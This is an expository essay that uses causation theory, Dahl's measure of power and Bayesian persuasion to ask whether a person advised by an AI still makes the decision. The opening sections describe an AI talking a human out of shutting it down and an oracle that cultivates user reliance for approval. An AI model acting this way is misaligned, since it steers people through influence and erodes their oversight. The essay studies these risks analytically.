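# Counterfactual tests of whether an advised person still makes the decision

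## What does the test ask, and why does it look right?

People who have the right to decide something often do so on someone else's advice. A counterfactual test is a way of telling whether they still made the decision. In its simplest form, the test is whether the person would have chosen differently without the advice. If so, the advice made the difference, and on this view the decision was not really theirs. Political scientists have used the same comparison to define power since the 1950s, and lawyers use a similar one to establish causation. AI safety researchers have recently adopted it to describe what a system could do to people just by talking to them.

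Interest in these tests comes from a gap in a popular plan for keeping powerful AI safe, which is to make it obedient. Herd (2025), in *Problems with instruction following as an alignment target*, describes the plan as a developer's honest claim that its first general-purpose AI will be safe "because it will do what we tell it to". Herd expects developers to try it, partly because it looks easier than teaching a machine human values. But people decide what to tell a system partly based on what it has told them. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, describes a human who wants to shut an AI down. The AI could disobey by disabling the shutdown button, or it could talk the human out of wanting to press it, which disobeys no order because the human never gives one. Byrnes counts both as failures of corrigibility, the property of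 letting human supervisors correct a system or switch it off.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models the same worry mathematically. The model concerns an oracle, an AI that can only send messages. Oberman argues that the danger builds up over a relationship, so a person's freedom to ignore the oracle in any single exchange doesn't make it harmless, as people had hoped. With probability ε the person does what the message directs, and otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. At ε = 0 the messages change nothing, and at ε = 1 the oracle, though it only gives advice, amounts to a direct agent acting through the person.

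In the model, ε changes with use. After each exchange it becomes (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε), where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If nothing fades and every message has η = 0.1, someone who starts by ignoring the advice follows it about 65% of the time after ten exchanges. Oberman's everyday example is a driver who begins by checking the suggested directions, stops checking because they are usually right, and a year later could not find the way alone. An oracle rewarded for its user's approval can earn more by building up reliance first, if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the best policy cultivates reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. Oberman calls the reliance equation a deliberate caricature. The model also leaves out a common response to advice, which is to use it in making one's own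 plan. For example, a driver might infer from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and take a third road.

Something like a high ε already occurs in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with chatbots, describes users who ask "what should I do", accept the scripts and timelines they get, and often return for their next instructions. Although these users make every request in the conversation, they decide very little of what happens.

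Organisations face a version of this problem too, because they tend to treat the final signature as the decision. The blogger benjosaur, in *Does the human still make the decision?*, builds AI tools in government under legal guidance that "decision making is not delegated" to AI, and doubts that the guidance is as clear as it sounds. For example, an AI might sort thousands of replies to a public consultation into themes before officials choose a policy. A different sorting might have given them a different story and a different range of reasonable policies. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes the same point using a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the official right to decide, and real authority belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that proposes the options can gain real authority while managers keep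 formal authority.

### What "would have chosen" means

A pension fund owns an office building, and one trustee has the right to sell it or keep it. An adviser sends her a survey of the building and recommends selling. The trustee is the *principal*, the person or body with the right to make the decision. The *adviser* is whoever or whatever gives the principal information, argument or a recommendation, such as a firm of surveyors or an AI system. The trustee has consulted the adviser but has not authorised it to act for her. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) draws this distinction for AI assistants, but also notes evidence that AI suggestions influence what people write even when they keep final approval. The *decision* is the choice between selling and keeping the building. The question is whether the trustee made the choice that her signature records.

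A *counterfactual* is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different: "without the survey she would have kept the building". Nobody can watch the situation it describes, so there has to be a rule for judging it. The usual rule comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) lays out. Take the situations in which the advice never came, and find the ones that differ least from what actually happened. If she keeps the building in the closest of them, the statement is true. Closeness normally means holding the past fixed up to the moment of the change. The trustee has the same building, the same accounts and the same temperament, some small accident stops the adviser's letter, and events then run on in the ordinary way. The rule also forbids what Lewis calls backtracking.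 Suppose the adviser writes only when surveyors find serious defects. It is tempting to reason that without a letter there would have been no defects, and that she would have kept a sound building. But the defects came before the letter, so they stay, and the question is what she would have done with a defective building and no letter. (What she would have had in place of the letter, silence or some other adviser, is a further choice, and it can change the answer.)

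### The test, and Dahl's definition of power

Write D(advice) for the choice the principal makes with the advice, and D(none) for the choice she would have made without it. The dependence test is then a single line:

**The principal made the decision if and only if D(advice) = D(none).**

Under the test, the decision was hers if she would have made the same choice without the advice, and not hers if she would have chosen differently. In the second case, her choice depends counterfactually on the advice. When the choice and the advice both actually occurred, Lewis calls this causal dependence, meaning that without the advice the choice would not have happened. But Lewis was defining causes, and his definition does not cover who owns a decision. The test adds the claim that a choice that depends on advice in this way does not belong to the person who made it, and that claim needs its own defence.

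The test looks right partly because the same comparison has long served as a definition of power. The political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) gives the classic statement: A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". Dahl imagines someone standing on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right, which they would have done anyway, and a policeman who directs cars to turn at a junction where they would normally go straight on. Drivers comply with both, but only the policeman has power over them, because only his order changes where the cars go. Max Weber's older definition, which Who Rules America's *Studying Power* sets beside Dahl's, emphasizes a will that prevails even against resistance. Because Dahl's emphasizes the difference in what people do, it also covers a trustee who offers no resistance.

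Dahl then gives the idea a number. Let p₁ be the probability that B does something after A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it when A does not act. The amount of A's power is

M = p₁ − p₂.

In the worked example, a student called Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from the professor leaves the chance at one in a hundred, so M = 0 and the request carries no power. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 99 in a hundred, so M = 0.98. M can also be negative, as when a son reliably goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. M does not depend on what A intended, which matters for advisers because a surveyor can affect whether a sale goes ahead without meaning to.

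One of Dahl's illustrations comes very close to the worry about obedient AI. The president of a corporation announces new policies, and the top officials always comply at once. An investigation finds that every policy came first from the head of the sales department. Dahl uses the story to show that power needs a time lag between A's act and B's response, so an investigator has to ask who spoke first. The story also shows that even perfect compliance is weak evidence of who runs the firm.

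The dependence test is cruder than M because it allows only yes or no. If the trustee would sell nine times in ten with the advice and three times in ten without it, M is 0.6, and Dahl would say that the adviser has a good deal of power over the sale. The test also assumes that there is a definite answer to what she would have done. Lewis later adapted the theory for matters of chance, so that an event depends on a cause if its chance would have been much lower without that cause, and the same change could be made to the test. Dahl wanted to compare amounts of power, for instance among United States senators, rather than establish whose decision anything was, and deliberately avoided the question of whether power is a kind of cause.

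Recent work on AI safety uses the same comparison. Max Harms's 2024 proposal, which Byrnes reviews, would penalise an AI for any gap between what its human values and what that human would have valued had the AI done nothing. Harms offered this as a stopgap, lacking a formal way to distinguish good counsel from manipulation. Oberman measures an oracle's power by how far its messages could move events from the course they would take if the human followed their own default. In a single step that distance cannot exceed ε, the probability that the human follows the oracle, so an oracle followed three times in ten can shift the probability of any outcome by at most 0.3. Dahl's M compares what happens after a particular act with what happens without it, while Oberman's measure takes the largest shift the oracle could cause with any messages. The dependence test is closer to M, since it concerns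 one piece of advice and one choice.

### Why it looks right

The test is simple. It compares two choices and needs no theory of autonomy and no inquiry into the trustee's state of mind. It also goes beyond formalities such as her signature or the president's announcement, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. People reason the same way when they defend themselves with "I would have done it anyway". Courts do too when they apply the standard "but for" test of causation, under which they ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act.

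It also looks measurable, since M is a difference between two probabilities and researchers can estimate probabilities by counting. But Dahl's own attempt shows how easily data for the second probability, the one for when a person does nothing, can be missing. With two colleagues, Dahl tried to rank 34 senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. The definition required comparing what the Senate did when a senator took a position with what it did when the senator took none. But the usable record was the roll call, which listed votes for or against and didn't show when a senator had done nothing. So the researchers compared bills that a senator supported with bills that the same senator opposed. Dahl acknowledges that the limits of the data changed the concept of power being measured. The trustee has even less data to count, because she sells the building only once. benjosaur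 adds that a different outcome is weak evidence in any single case, since different people working without AI would also reach different conclusions. AI changes the spread of outcomes over many cases.

### Four sales of one building

In each of the following cases, the adviser recommends a sale, the trustee signs identical paperwork, and the fund sells. The cases differ in what the trustee does with the advice and what she would have done without it.

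In case A she had meant to keep the building for its rent. She reads the survey, which reports corrosion in the steel frame, has a second engineer inspect the frame, compares the repair bill with the fund's accounts, and decides to sell. In case B she had also meant to keep the building, but she signs the sale contract without reading it because the adviser sent it. In case C she also signs without reading, but if she had received no advice she would have gone through the figures herself and sold. In case D she reads the survey, thinks the decision through and sells, as she would have done from the accounts alone.

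| Case | What she does with the advice | D(advice) | D(none) | Did she decide, under the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads it, checks it, changes her mind | Sell | Keep | No |
| B | Signs unread | Sell | Keep | No |
| C | Signs unread | Sell | Sell | Yes |
| D | Reads it and works the matter out | Sell | Sell | Yes |

Few people would quarrel with the verdicts on B and D. The disputed ones are A and C.

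## Why does useful advice fail the test?

In case A the trustee planned to keep the building, and sold it after reading the survey and checking it with a second engineer. Most people would say that she made the decision, and made it well, yet she fails the dependence test. The same thing happens with any adviser worth consulting, and the argument has three steps:

1. Advice is useful for a decision only if it could change the choice.
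2. Under the dependence test, the principal has lost every choice that advice changed.
3. So the only advisers who are sure to pass are those whose advice never matters.

A trustee with a useful adviser can still pass the test. Surveyors often confirm what she already had in mind, and then D(advice) and D(none) are the same. But she pays for a survey because the surveyor might tell her something else, and when that changes her decision, she fails.

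Advice can lead to *improvement*, in which the principal judges better but the judgment is still their own, or to *replacement*, in which the adviser's judgment settles the choice instead. People who worry about advisers worry about replacement. The dependence test cannot distinguish the two, since either can change the decision from "keep" to "sell".

### What a survey is worth

The claim that useful advice must be able to change the choice has a mathematical basis. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding, and another given everything a bettor could find out. Ayer asked why the bettor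 should prefer the second probability if both are correct for the evidence behind them. Good answered that people who act on more evidence can expect to do at least as well. Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published one in 1931.

The trustee's building shows how it works. Suppose that keeping a sound building is worth 100 to the fund, keeping a defective one costs 200, and selling is worth 0 either way. The chance of a defect is 0.3. If she keeps the building without advice, she expects

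0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10.

That beats selling, so she keeps it. Now suppose someone offers her a free and perfect survey. In 70% of cases it shows a sound frame, and she keeps the building and gains 100. In the other 30% it shows a defect, and she sells for 0. She now expects

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70.

The survey is worth 60 to her. All of that comes from the 30% of cases in which she changes her mind, each of which saves the fund from a loss of 200. In the other 70% she does what she would have done anyway.

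The general proof has the same structure. Let V(a, e) be the part of an act's expected value that comes from the cases where the survey gives result e. Without the survey she must choose one act for all results, and expects

maxₐ Σₑ V(a, e).

With the survey she can choose the best act for each result separately, and expects

Σₑ maxₐ V(a, e).

She can't do worse with the survey, because she could ignore the result and pick the same act either way. She does equally well without it only when a single act is best, or ties for best, whatever the result. In her case V(keep, sound) is 70, V(keep, defective) is −60, and the value of selling is 0 for both results. Choosing one act for both results gives her at most 10, while choosing the best act for each gives her 70 + 0 = 70.

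So she can learn something true from a survey that is worth nothing to her. With these payoffs, keeping the building is worth 100 − 300p, where p is the chance of a defect, so she should keep it as long as p is below one third. Suppose a cursory survey is equally likely to lower her estimate of p to 0.28 or raise it to 0.32. She keeps the building either way, and her expected payoff is still 10. A surveyor who sold only surveys like this would always pass the dependence test.

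Realistic surveys fall in between. A survey that detects 90% of defects and wrongly reports a defect in 10% of sound buildings is worth 47 to her. She changes her mind in 34% of all cases, and in 7% of all cases she sells a sound building. The test does not distinguish these mistaken sales from the well-founded ones.

Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* that the theorem assumes the evidence is free, gathering it does not alter the facts, and the person expects to reason properly from it afterwards. To show how gathering evidence can alter the facts, Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion clearly false and examines the presuppositions behind the proof. But evidence does harm in these exceptions, so they don't support the test.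 A defender of the test would need cases in which evidence improves a decision without being able to change it.

A better objection is that advice can be useful without changing the choice. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that where a person could in principle rank the options alone, an AI system makes the work quicker as well as more accurate. A trustee who would have reached the same answer after a week with the accounts gets it in an hour, so she passes the test and still benefits from the time saved. She might also value a survey because it reassures the fund's members. So step 1 holds only as a claim about quality, that an adviser who can never change the choice cannot make it better.

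The narrower claim is enough, because people mostly consult surveyors, doctors and lawyers in case their own judgement is wrong. Villiger's account also shows how many ways advice can change a person's mind. To choose rationally, a person needs beliefs about what the options are, what each could lead to, how likely each outcome is and how much it would be worth. An adviser can supply any of these. If the surveyor mentions that the fund could lease the building to a tenant who would repair it, and the trustee would never have thought of that herself, she is bound to fail the test if she chooses the lease.

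### How an adviser can steer a rational listener

A well-known result in economics shows that an adviser can steer a perfectly rational person with true evidence alone. It is therefore not enough to repair the test by counting a changed decision as the principal's own when, and only when, she changed her mind by rationally updating her beliefs on true evidence.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor, who always wants a conviction, chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full result. The judge knows how the investigation works and why the prosecutor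 chose it.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everybody. A complete investigation would reveal the truth each time, and she would convict 30%. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. The judge knows that half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, so convicting is as good as acquitting, and the model assumes that she then convicts. She convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

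Nobody has lied to the judge, and she has made no error of reasoning. She reaches the correct verdict for 70 defendants in 100, the 30 who are guilty and the 40 she acquits. With no investigation she would have acquitted all 100 and also been correct for 70, the innocent ones. So the prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as a complete investigation would produce, and the judge's verdicts are no more accurate than if she had heard nothing. Nearly the same result holds without the exact tie at one half. If the prosecutor designs the investigation to leave her 51% sure of guilt, she strictly prefers to convict. She still convicts about 59 defendants in 100 and reaches the correct verdict in about 71 cases.

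The design works because the judge's choice changes at a threshold. The prosecutor loses nothing by clearing 40 innocent people, since the judge would have acquitted them anyway, and clearing them makes the incriminating results believable. Kamenica and Gentzkow see the same logic in a car salesman who tells some customers that a car isn't for them so that the others will be more willing to buy.

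The trustee is easier to steer than the judge because she is already close to selling. Suppose the surveyor earns a commission if the building sells, and proposes an inspection so sensitive that it finds corrosion in every defective frame and in six out of seven sound ones. Of 100 buildings like hers, 30 are defective and show corrosion, 60 are sound and show corrosion, and 10 are sound and show none. After a report of corrosion, the chance of a serious defect is 30 in 90, exactly her threshold of one third for selling. If she follows the adviser when the options tie, as the judge does, she sells nine times in ten.

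| Survey | Choices changed from "keep" to "sell" | What she expects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 |
| Perfect | 30% | 70 |
| Designed to bring about a sale | 90% | 10 |

The steering survey changes three times as many choices as the perfect one but is worth nothing to her. It doesn't make her worse off on average either, because, by Good's theorem, a rational person who could ignore the evidence can't expect to lose by using it. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harmed its targets, this would suggest they were not fully rational. An auditor who checked only whether the fund had lost money by listening would therefore clear this surveyor.

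The second engineer protects the trustee in case A. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that when the judge receives an incriminating result, even a small amount of further information would leave her better off, because she is indifferent between two choices. If the second engineer inspects the 90 buildings with reported corrosion, perfectly and for free, the trustee keeps the 60 sound ones and expects 70 again.

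Another of their results is that any investigation, however elaborate, can be replaced by a recommendation alone, which a rational listener will always follow and which leads to the same pattern of choices. A trustee who studies the evidence could therefore sell the same buildings as one who is told only "sell" or "keep", and no comparison of choices with and without advice could tell the two apart. The listener in the model, unlike the trustee in case B who signs the contract unread, follows the recommendation because she knows how the adviser produces it and has worked out that following it is best.

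Advice can also change the listener's aims, which neither the prosecutor nor the surveyor on commission does. Villiger takes up Sharadin's argument that systems that predict people's preferences can become more accurate by changing those preferences to match the predictions. People tend to like what they have seen often, so in Villiger's example a viewer who keeps accepting moderately enjoyable film suggestions may come to prefer that kind of film. The figure of 60 for the perfect survey assumes that the trustee's payoffs stay the same. If an adviser gradually persuaded her that rent hardly matters, the calculation would give different answers with her old and new payoffs, and the theorem doesn't determine which to use.

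### Is rational persuasion a form of power?

Political theorists ran into the same difficulty when they asked whether changing someone's mind by argument is an exercise of power. Dahl's definition of power seems to make it one. Burnell and Reeve (1984), in *Persuasion as a Political Concept*, model their account of persuasion on Dahl's definition. On their account, A gets B to do or believe something B otherwise would not, by presenting reasons or the consequences of the alternatives. They note that theorists disagree about whether this is power, which Felix Oppenheim thought it was and William Connolly thought it wasn't.

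The political theorist Lukes (2005), in *Power*, whose central essay dates from 1974, answers "yes and no" to the question of whether rational persuasion is a form of power. He says yes because A causes B to do or think what B would not otherwise do or think. He says no because B accepts A's reasons autonomously, so the reasons, or B's acceptance of them, seem responsible for the change. Lukes suspects that this is "a fundamental (Kantian) antinomy", a contradiction between two seemingly well-founded claims, with causality on one side and autonomy and reason on the other. He sees no way to resolve it.

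For the trustee, at least part of the conflict goes away, because the survey was only one of many causes of the sale. The sale also depended on the corrosion, the second engineer, the fund's accounts and the trustee herself. If she had been unable to compare a repair bill with a balance sheet, the same survey might have changed nothing. Anyone who applies the dependence test treats the adviser's contribution as if it excluded hers, but an event can depend on several things at once.

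Burnell and Reeve describe a case in which an adviser affects a decision but plainly doesn't control it. A government minister tries to stop a strike by telling union members that it would break their own rules, because only 64% voted for it and the rules require 66%. One undecided member is impressed that so many colleagues want to strike, and joins them. Burnell and Reeve conclude that the figures persuaded the member and the minister did not. If the member would otherwise have stayed at work, then under the dependence test the decision to strike wasn't the member's. But it wasn't the minister's either, since the minister wanted the opposite, and nobody else could sensibly claim it.

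Some conflict remains, because Lukes's "no" depends on the word "autonomously". The judge in the prosecutor's courtroom uses her own judgment in accepting every piece of evidence, yet the prosecutor still chose her conviction rate. If rational acceptance were enough to make a decision wholly one's own, we would have no reason to object to that courtroom.

The philosopher Forst (2015) argues in *Noumenal Power* ("noumenal" here means existing in thought) that good advice can be an exercise of power. A has power over B if A can lead B to a thought or action that would not have come about otherwise, and this power works by changing the reasons on which B acts. A threat can do that, and so can a seduction, an ideology or "a well-founded recommendation". Power in this sense is neither good nor bad in itself. B must still be an agent with at least one alternative. If A handcuffs B and carries B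 away, B does nothing, and A has used force instead of power. A kidnapper whose threats nobody takes seriously any more can still kill, but has lost power over the victim.

Forst's definition contains the same "otherwise" clause as Dahl's, and Forst acknowledges the similarity. Dahl measured how far A changes B's behaviour, while Forst looks at how A changes it. Lukes's original essay defined power as affecting people contrary to their interests. Forst replies that this describes domination, which is one kind of power, and notes that Lukes has since come to agree.

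This matters for step 2 because much of the dependence test's appeal comes from its likeness to Dahl's definition of power, and Forst shows that one can accept such a definition without accepting the test. In case A, the surveyor has power over the trustee, but the trustee still acts for a reason that she understands and could have rejected. The surveyor therefore has power over the trustee's choice without taking it away.

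However, Forst's account doesn't separate case A from case B, because the trustee who signs the contract without reading it also acts on a reason, that the adviser sent it. In *Noumenal power revisited*, a reply to critics, Forst (2018) stresses that the account is descriptive. Power works when people accept the reasons that someone means them to accept, whether through persuasion, fear or delusion, and judging those reasons takes a separate theory. In *Noumenal power*, a critique of Forst's article, Lukes (2018) objects that power need not involve intention. The example of advisers supports the objection. A surveyor who reports corrosion and doesn't care what happens next can change the trustee's choice as much as one who wants a commission, yet on Forst's definition only the second exercises power.

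### Two defences of the test

A defender could give up step 2 and keep the test as a first screen, which would pick out the choices that advice changed so that someone could check them for signs of replacement. If a fund with 100 buildings like the trustee's hired the perfect surveyor, the screen would produce 30 files, all of them improvements. With the surveyor on commission, it would produce 90 files, 60 of them sales of sound buildings. In both cases the reader would still have to tell improvement from replacement, because the screen removes only the files in which nothing changed. Even removing those may not help, because one of them could be case C, where the trustee signed without reading but would have sold anyway.

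The screen does work for the narrower question of whether the advice cost the fund money. If the fund would have sold the same building on the same terms without the adviser, the recommendation didn't make it poorer. But a screen that works for that question may not work for the separate question of whether the trustee made the decision.

A screen also does damage if someone attaches a penalty to it. An adviser who is penalized each time a client changes their mind will learn to recommend what the client already intended. The penalty that Max Harms proposed for an AI that shifts its human's values runs this risk. A surveyor who never changed the trustee's mind would cost the fund 60 per building compared with one who told her what the steel was like.

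The other defence is that the share of changed choices matters. An adviser who changes one choice in twenty is perhaps acceptable, but one who changes nine in ten has taken over. However, this share depends on the principal as much as on the adviser. Suppose a surveyor who is always right advises two trustees who always act on the findings. Alone, one trustee would be right about 95 times out of 100 and the other about 55. The surveyor changes 5 choices for the first trustee and 45 for the second, while doing the same job for both. Judged by the share, an excellent adviser can seem to have taken over because the principal is a poor judge.

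The share of choices that advice changes also depends on the buildings. With a 0.3 chance of a defect, the perfect survey changes 30 choices in 100 and is worth 60. If the chance is 0.4, keeping the building is worth −20 without advice, so without advice the trustee would sell every time. The same survey now leads her to keep the 60 sound buildings in 100, so it changes twice as many choices but is still worth 60.

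Part of this defence holds. With only two options, an adviser can't correct more choices than the principal would have got wrong. Alone, the trustee would keep all 100 buildings and be wrong about 30. If a surveyor changes 90 of her choices, at least 60 of the changes must be mistakes. For the judge, who alone would be wrong about 30 defendants, 60 changed verdicts mean at least 30 wrong convictions, and there are exactly 30. So a share well above the principal's own error rate is a warning. An investigator learns little from a share no higher than that rate, because a surveyor who talked a trusting client into selling 30 sound buildings would change the same 30% of choices as one who corrected all 30 mistakes. To use the warning, the investigator has to know how often the trustee would have been wrong alone, which means knowing what she would have done with each building and which buildings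 had sound frames.

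## Can an adviser take over a decision that would have been the same anyway?

In case C, the trustee signed the contract unread, but she would have sold anyway after her own analysis. An investigator who examines only the choices that advice changed will miss this case. The trustee passes the dependence test, yet she never opened the accounts or compared the rent with the cost of repairs.

The verdict looks stranger next to case B, where she also signed without reading but would otherwise have kept the building. The two cases differ only in what she would have done without the advice, and in case C she gets credit for an analysis she didn't do.

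The more skilled the trustee is, the more lost decisions the test misses. Suppose the surveyor is always right, and the trustee, who would be right about 95 times in 100 on her own, stops reading and signs whatever the surveyor sends. An investigator using the test will find about 5 lost decisions in 100, the ones she would have got wrong. She didn't judge the other 95 either, but they pass because she would have reached the same answer.

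### One cause forestalls another

Philosophers call this *preemption*, where one cause brings about a result and stops another that would have brought about the same result. (The legal philosopher Joseph Raz uses "pre-emptive" differently, for a reason that replaces a person's other reasons.) Lewis raised the problem in 1973, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two assassins who aim at a dictator. A fires and hits. B sees A pull the trigger and doesn't fire. A's shot killed the dictator even though the death did not depend on it, because B would have killed the dictator if A hadn't fired.

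In case C the recommendation corresponds to A and the trustee's own analysis to B. Because of the recommendation, she doesn't open the accounts or start the analysis that would have led to the same sale. (The trustee is the backup here, unlike in cases where an adviser would step in only if she leaned the wrong way.) A killed the dictator even though the death did not depend on A. The dependence test likewise overlooks the recommendation's role, and it also assigns the decision to the trustee, which is like convicting B of the murder because B would have committed it.

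The comparison is imperfect because nobody was entitled to shoot the dictator, whereas the trustee was entitled to sell the building and may be content with a sale she would have chosen herself. Judges have considered a similar point in disputes about a wife who signed under her husband's influence but would have signed anyway. The trustee's contentment is relevant to whether the sale harmed the fund, but even if it did no harm, someone else may still have made the decision.

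### Two advisers at once

In *overdetermination*, two causes operate together, each is sufficient alone, and neither stops the other from operating. The trustee of case B would keep the building if left alone but signs whatever an adviser sends. This time a surveyor and a broker both recommend the sale, in letters that arrive in the same post. If either letter had failed to arrive, she would have sold on the other, so the sale depends on neither. She would have kept the building if both had failed to arrive.

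Someone who tests the advisers one at a time will therefore conclude that neither took the decision from her. A defender of the test can answer that "without the advice" means without any advice, so the test has to remove both letters. That resolves this case but not case C, where the other sufficient cause is the trustee's own judgement.

Lukes found the same difficulty in Dahl's definition of power. Suppose that, at the same moment, A and a second person each do something sufficient to change B's course. If either had done nothing, B would still have changed course, so Dahl's M is zero for both. Lukes thinks it pointless to ask which of them made the difference. Both exercised power in what Lukes calls the *operative* sense, because each did something sufficient for the result, but neither did so in the *effective* sense, which requires that B would have acted differently if that person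 had not intervened. The operative sense also rests on a counterfactual, about what B would have done without A and without any other sufficient condition.

Lukes drew the distinction for two people who both intervene, and it may not cover case C. Lukes measures an intervention against "a normally ongoing situation", and this trustee would normally study the accounts and sell. The adviser therefore seems to have no power over the sale in either sense. But Lukes uses "do" broadly enough to include thinking, wanting and feeling, and without the recommendation the trustee would have thought the sale through. So the adviser had effective power over whether she thought it through, but not over whether it took place.

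In other cases, both causes run to completion but only one produces the effect. A sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers hear both and advance. They obey the senior officer, so they advance because of the major's order, not the sergeant's. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, who first described such cases, called them *trumping*.

Trumping fits case D, in which the trustee works the matter out for herself. Suppose she would have kept the building if her own analysis had favoured keeping it, whatever the adviser wrote. Then her judgement outranks the recommendation as the major outranks the sergeant. Another trustee might do exactly the same things on the day but have been willing to sell on the adviser's word even against her own figures, so her sale is overdetermined. Both trustees pass the dependence test, and an investigator would have to know what each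 does when she and the adviser disagree to tell them apart.

*Causes and Explanations* (2005), by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, makes a similar point about the soldiers, treating the story as incomplete until it specifies how a soldier responds to the two orders. If a soldier responds to the two shouts as a single signal, both orders are causes. If the soldier first checks whether the major has spoken, only the major's order is a cause. If the soldier first checks that the orders agree, and then listens to the sergeant because the sergeant's accent is clearer, the sergeant's order is the cause. Likewise, whether one or both of the letters on a trustee's desk caused her decision depends on how she used them.

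### Lewis's chains of dependence

Lewis's 1973 repair keeps counterfactual dependence but applies it link by link. One event causes another if a chain of actual events connects them, each depending on the one before. In the assassins case, the bullet in mid-air is the middle link. It would not have been there if A had not taken aim. By then B had already held fire, so without the bullet the dictator would have lived. A's aim therefore caused the death, since no such chain is broken, whereas none leads from B's aim to the death.

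Case C contains a chain of counterfactual dependence if time is short. Suppose the buyer's offer lapses on Friday and the trustee would need three days to go through the accounts. The recommendation arrives on Monday. By Thursday she has not opened the accounts, and she intends to sign on the adviser's word. She would not have had that intention without the recommendation. If she had lost it on Thursday, she would have had no time left to analyse the accounts, and the offer would have lapsed. The chain runs from recommendation to intention to sale, so the adviser caused the sale.

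Without the deadline, the sale no longer depends on the trustee's intention. If her intention had vanished on Thursday, she would have opened the accounts on Friday and sold the building the following week. This breaks the chain of dependence from the recommendation to the sale, so under the 1973 theory the recommendation did not cause the sale, although she has exercised no more judgment than before.

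Philosophers discuss this weakness through Ned Hall's example of *late preemption*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. Throughout the flight of Suzy's rock, the bottle would have shattered without it, because Billy's was on the way. Chains of dependence fail to link a cause to its result whenever a second cause stays available until the result occurs.

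Lewis resisted the reply that a sale next week would have been a different sale. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, gives one of his reasons, which is that people happily treat a postponed seminar as the same seminar. Another is that the reply would make too many things count as causes. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner would become a cause of death, because without it the victim would have died at a different time.

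Chains also produce causes that few people would accept. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking allowed the walk to continue, so by Lewis's definition the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking. Advice can have the same structure. Suppose an adviser writes to a trustee that the fund's building will be sold on Friday unless she objects. She wants to keep the building, so she objects, and the fund keeps it. A chain runs from the letter through her objection to the fund's keeping the building, so the adviser who tried to sell it counts as a cause of its not being sold. Lewis accepted such verdicts, and thought people reject them because they confuse what such events usually cause with what this one caused.

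In 1986 Lewis cautiously proposed another repair, *quasi-dependence*, which compares the actual process with an identical one that has no backup. For case C, the comparison is case B, where the same steps lead from contract to signature and the sale does depend on the recommendation. So the recommendation counts as a cause in case C too, with or without a deadline, which captures why the two cases seem alike. Lewis later gave the idea up, partly because of trumping. The sergeant's shout reaches the soldiers just as it would have if the major had been silent, so it would count as a cause of the advance.

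### Whether, when and how

Lewis's 2000 theory replaces the single comparison between an event and its absence with comparisons among many slightly different versions of the event, at other times or in other forms. The event *influences* an effect if, across a substantial range of these versions, whether, when or how the effect occurs varies with them. One event causes another if a chain of influence connects them. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because a slightly earlier or harder throw would have shattered the bottle a little earlier or differently, while small changes to Billy's throw would have changed nothing.

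In case C the adviser's influence is plain. The trustee signs unread, so if the letter had given a lower price, a different buyer or a later date, she would have signed for that instead. A slightly different rent in the accounts on her shelf would not have changed the sale, because she never opened them. An investigator could look for this pattern by asking where the terms of a sale came from.

But the trustee in case A also responds to what the adviser sends. If the survey had reported worse corrosion, she would have faced a larger repair bill and perhaps accepted a lower price. If it had reported very little, she might have kept the building. Whether a trustee studies the evidence closely or signs without reading, her decision varies with what the adviser sends, so the adviser influences the sale in both cases.

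The theory also misses some causes. Collins describes a wizard who can cast only one spell, at one time of day, while a rival stands ready with the same spell. The first wizard's spell turns a prince into a frog, but it cannot be altered slightly, so there are no variations for the result to depend on. An adviser might similarly be able to send only the fund's standard contract on a fixed date, or nothing. If the trustee's own analysis would have led to the same contract on the same date, then under the theory the adviser has no influence on the sale, even though the trustee signs without reading.

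Treating every influence on an event as a cause of it also counts too many things as causes. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes December rain that delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences when the fire occurs, but we would ordinarily call it a cause of the delay, not of the fire. Similarly, a courier who delivers the adviser's contract a day late influences when the sale occurs, but nobody would say the courier had any part in the decision.

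### Holding her own analysis fixed

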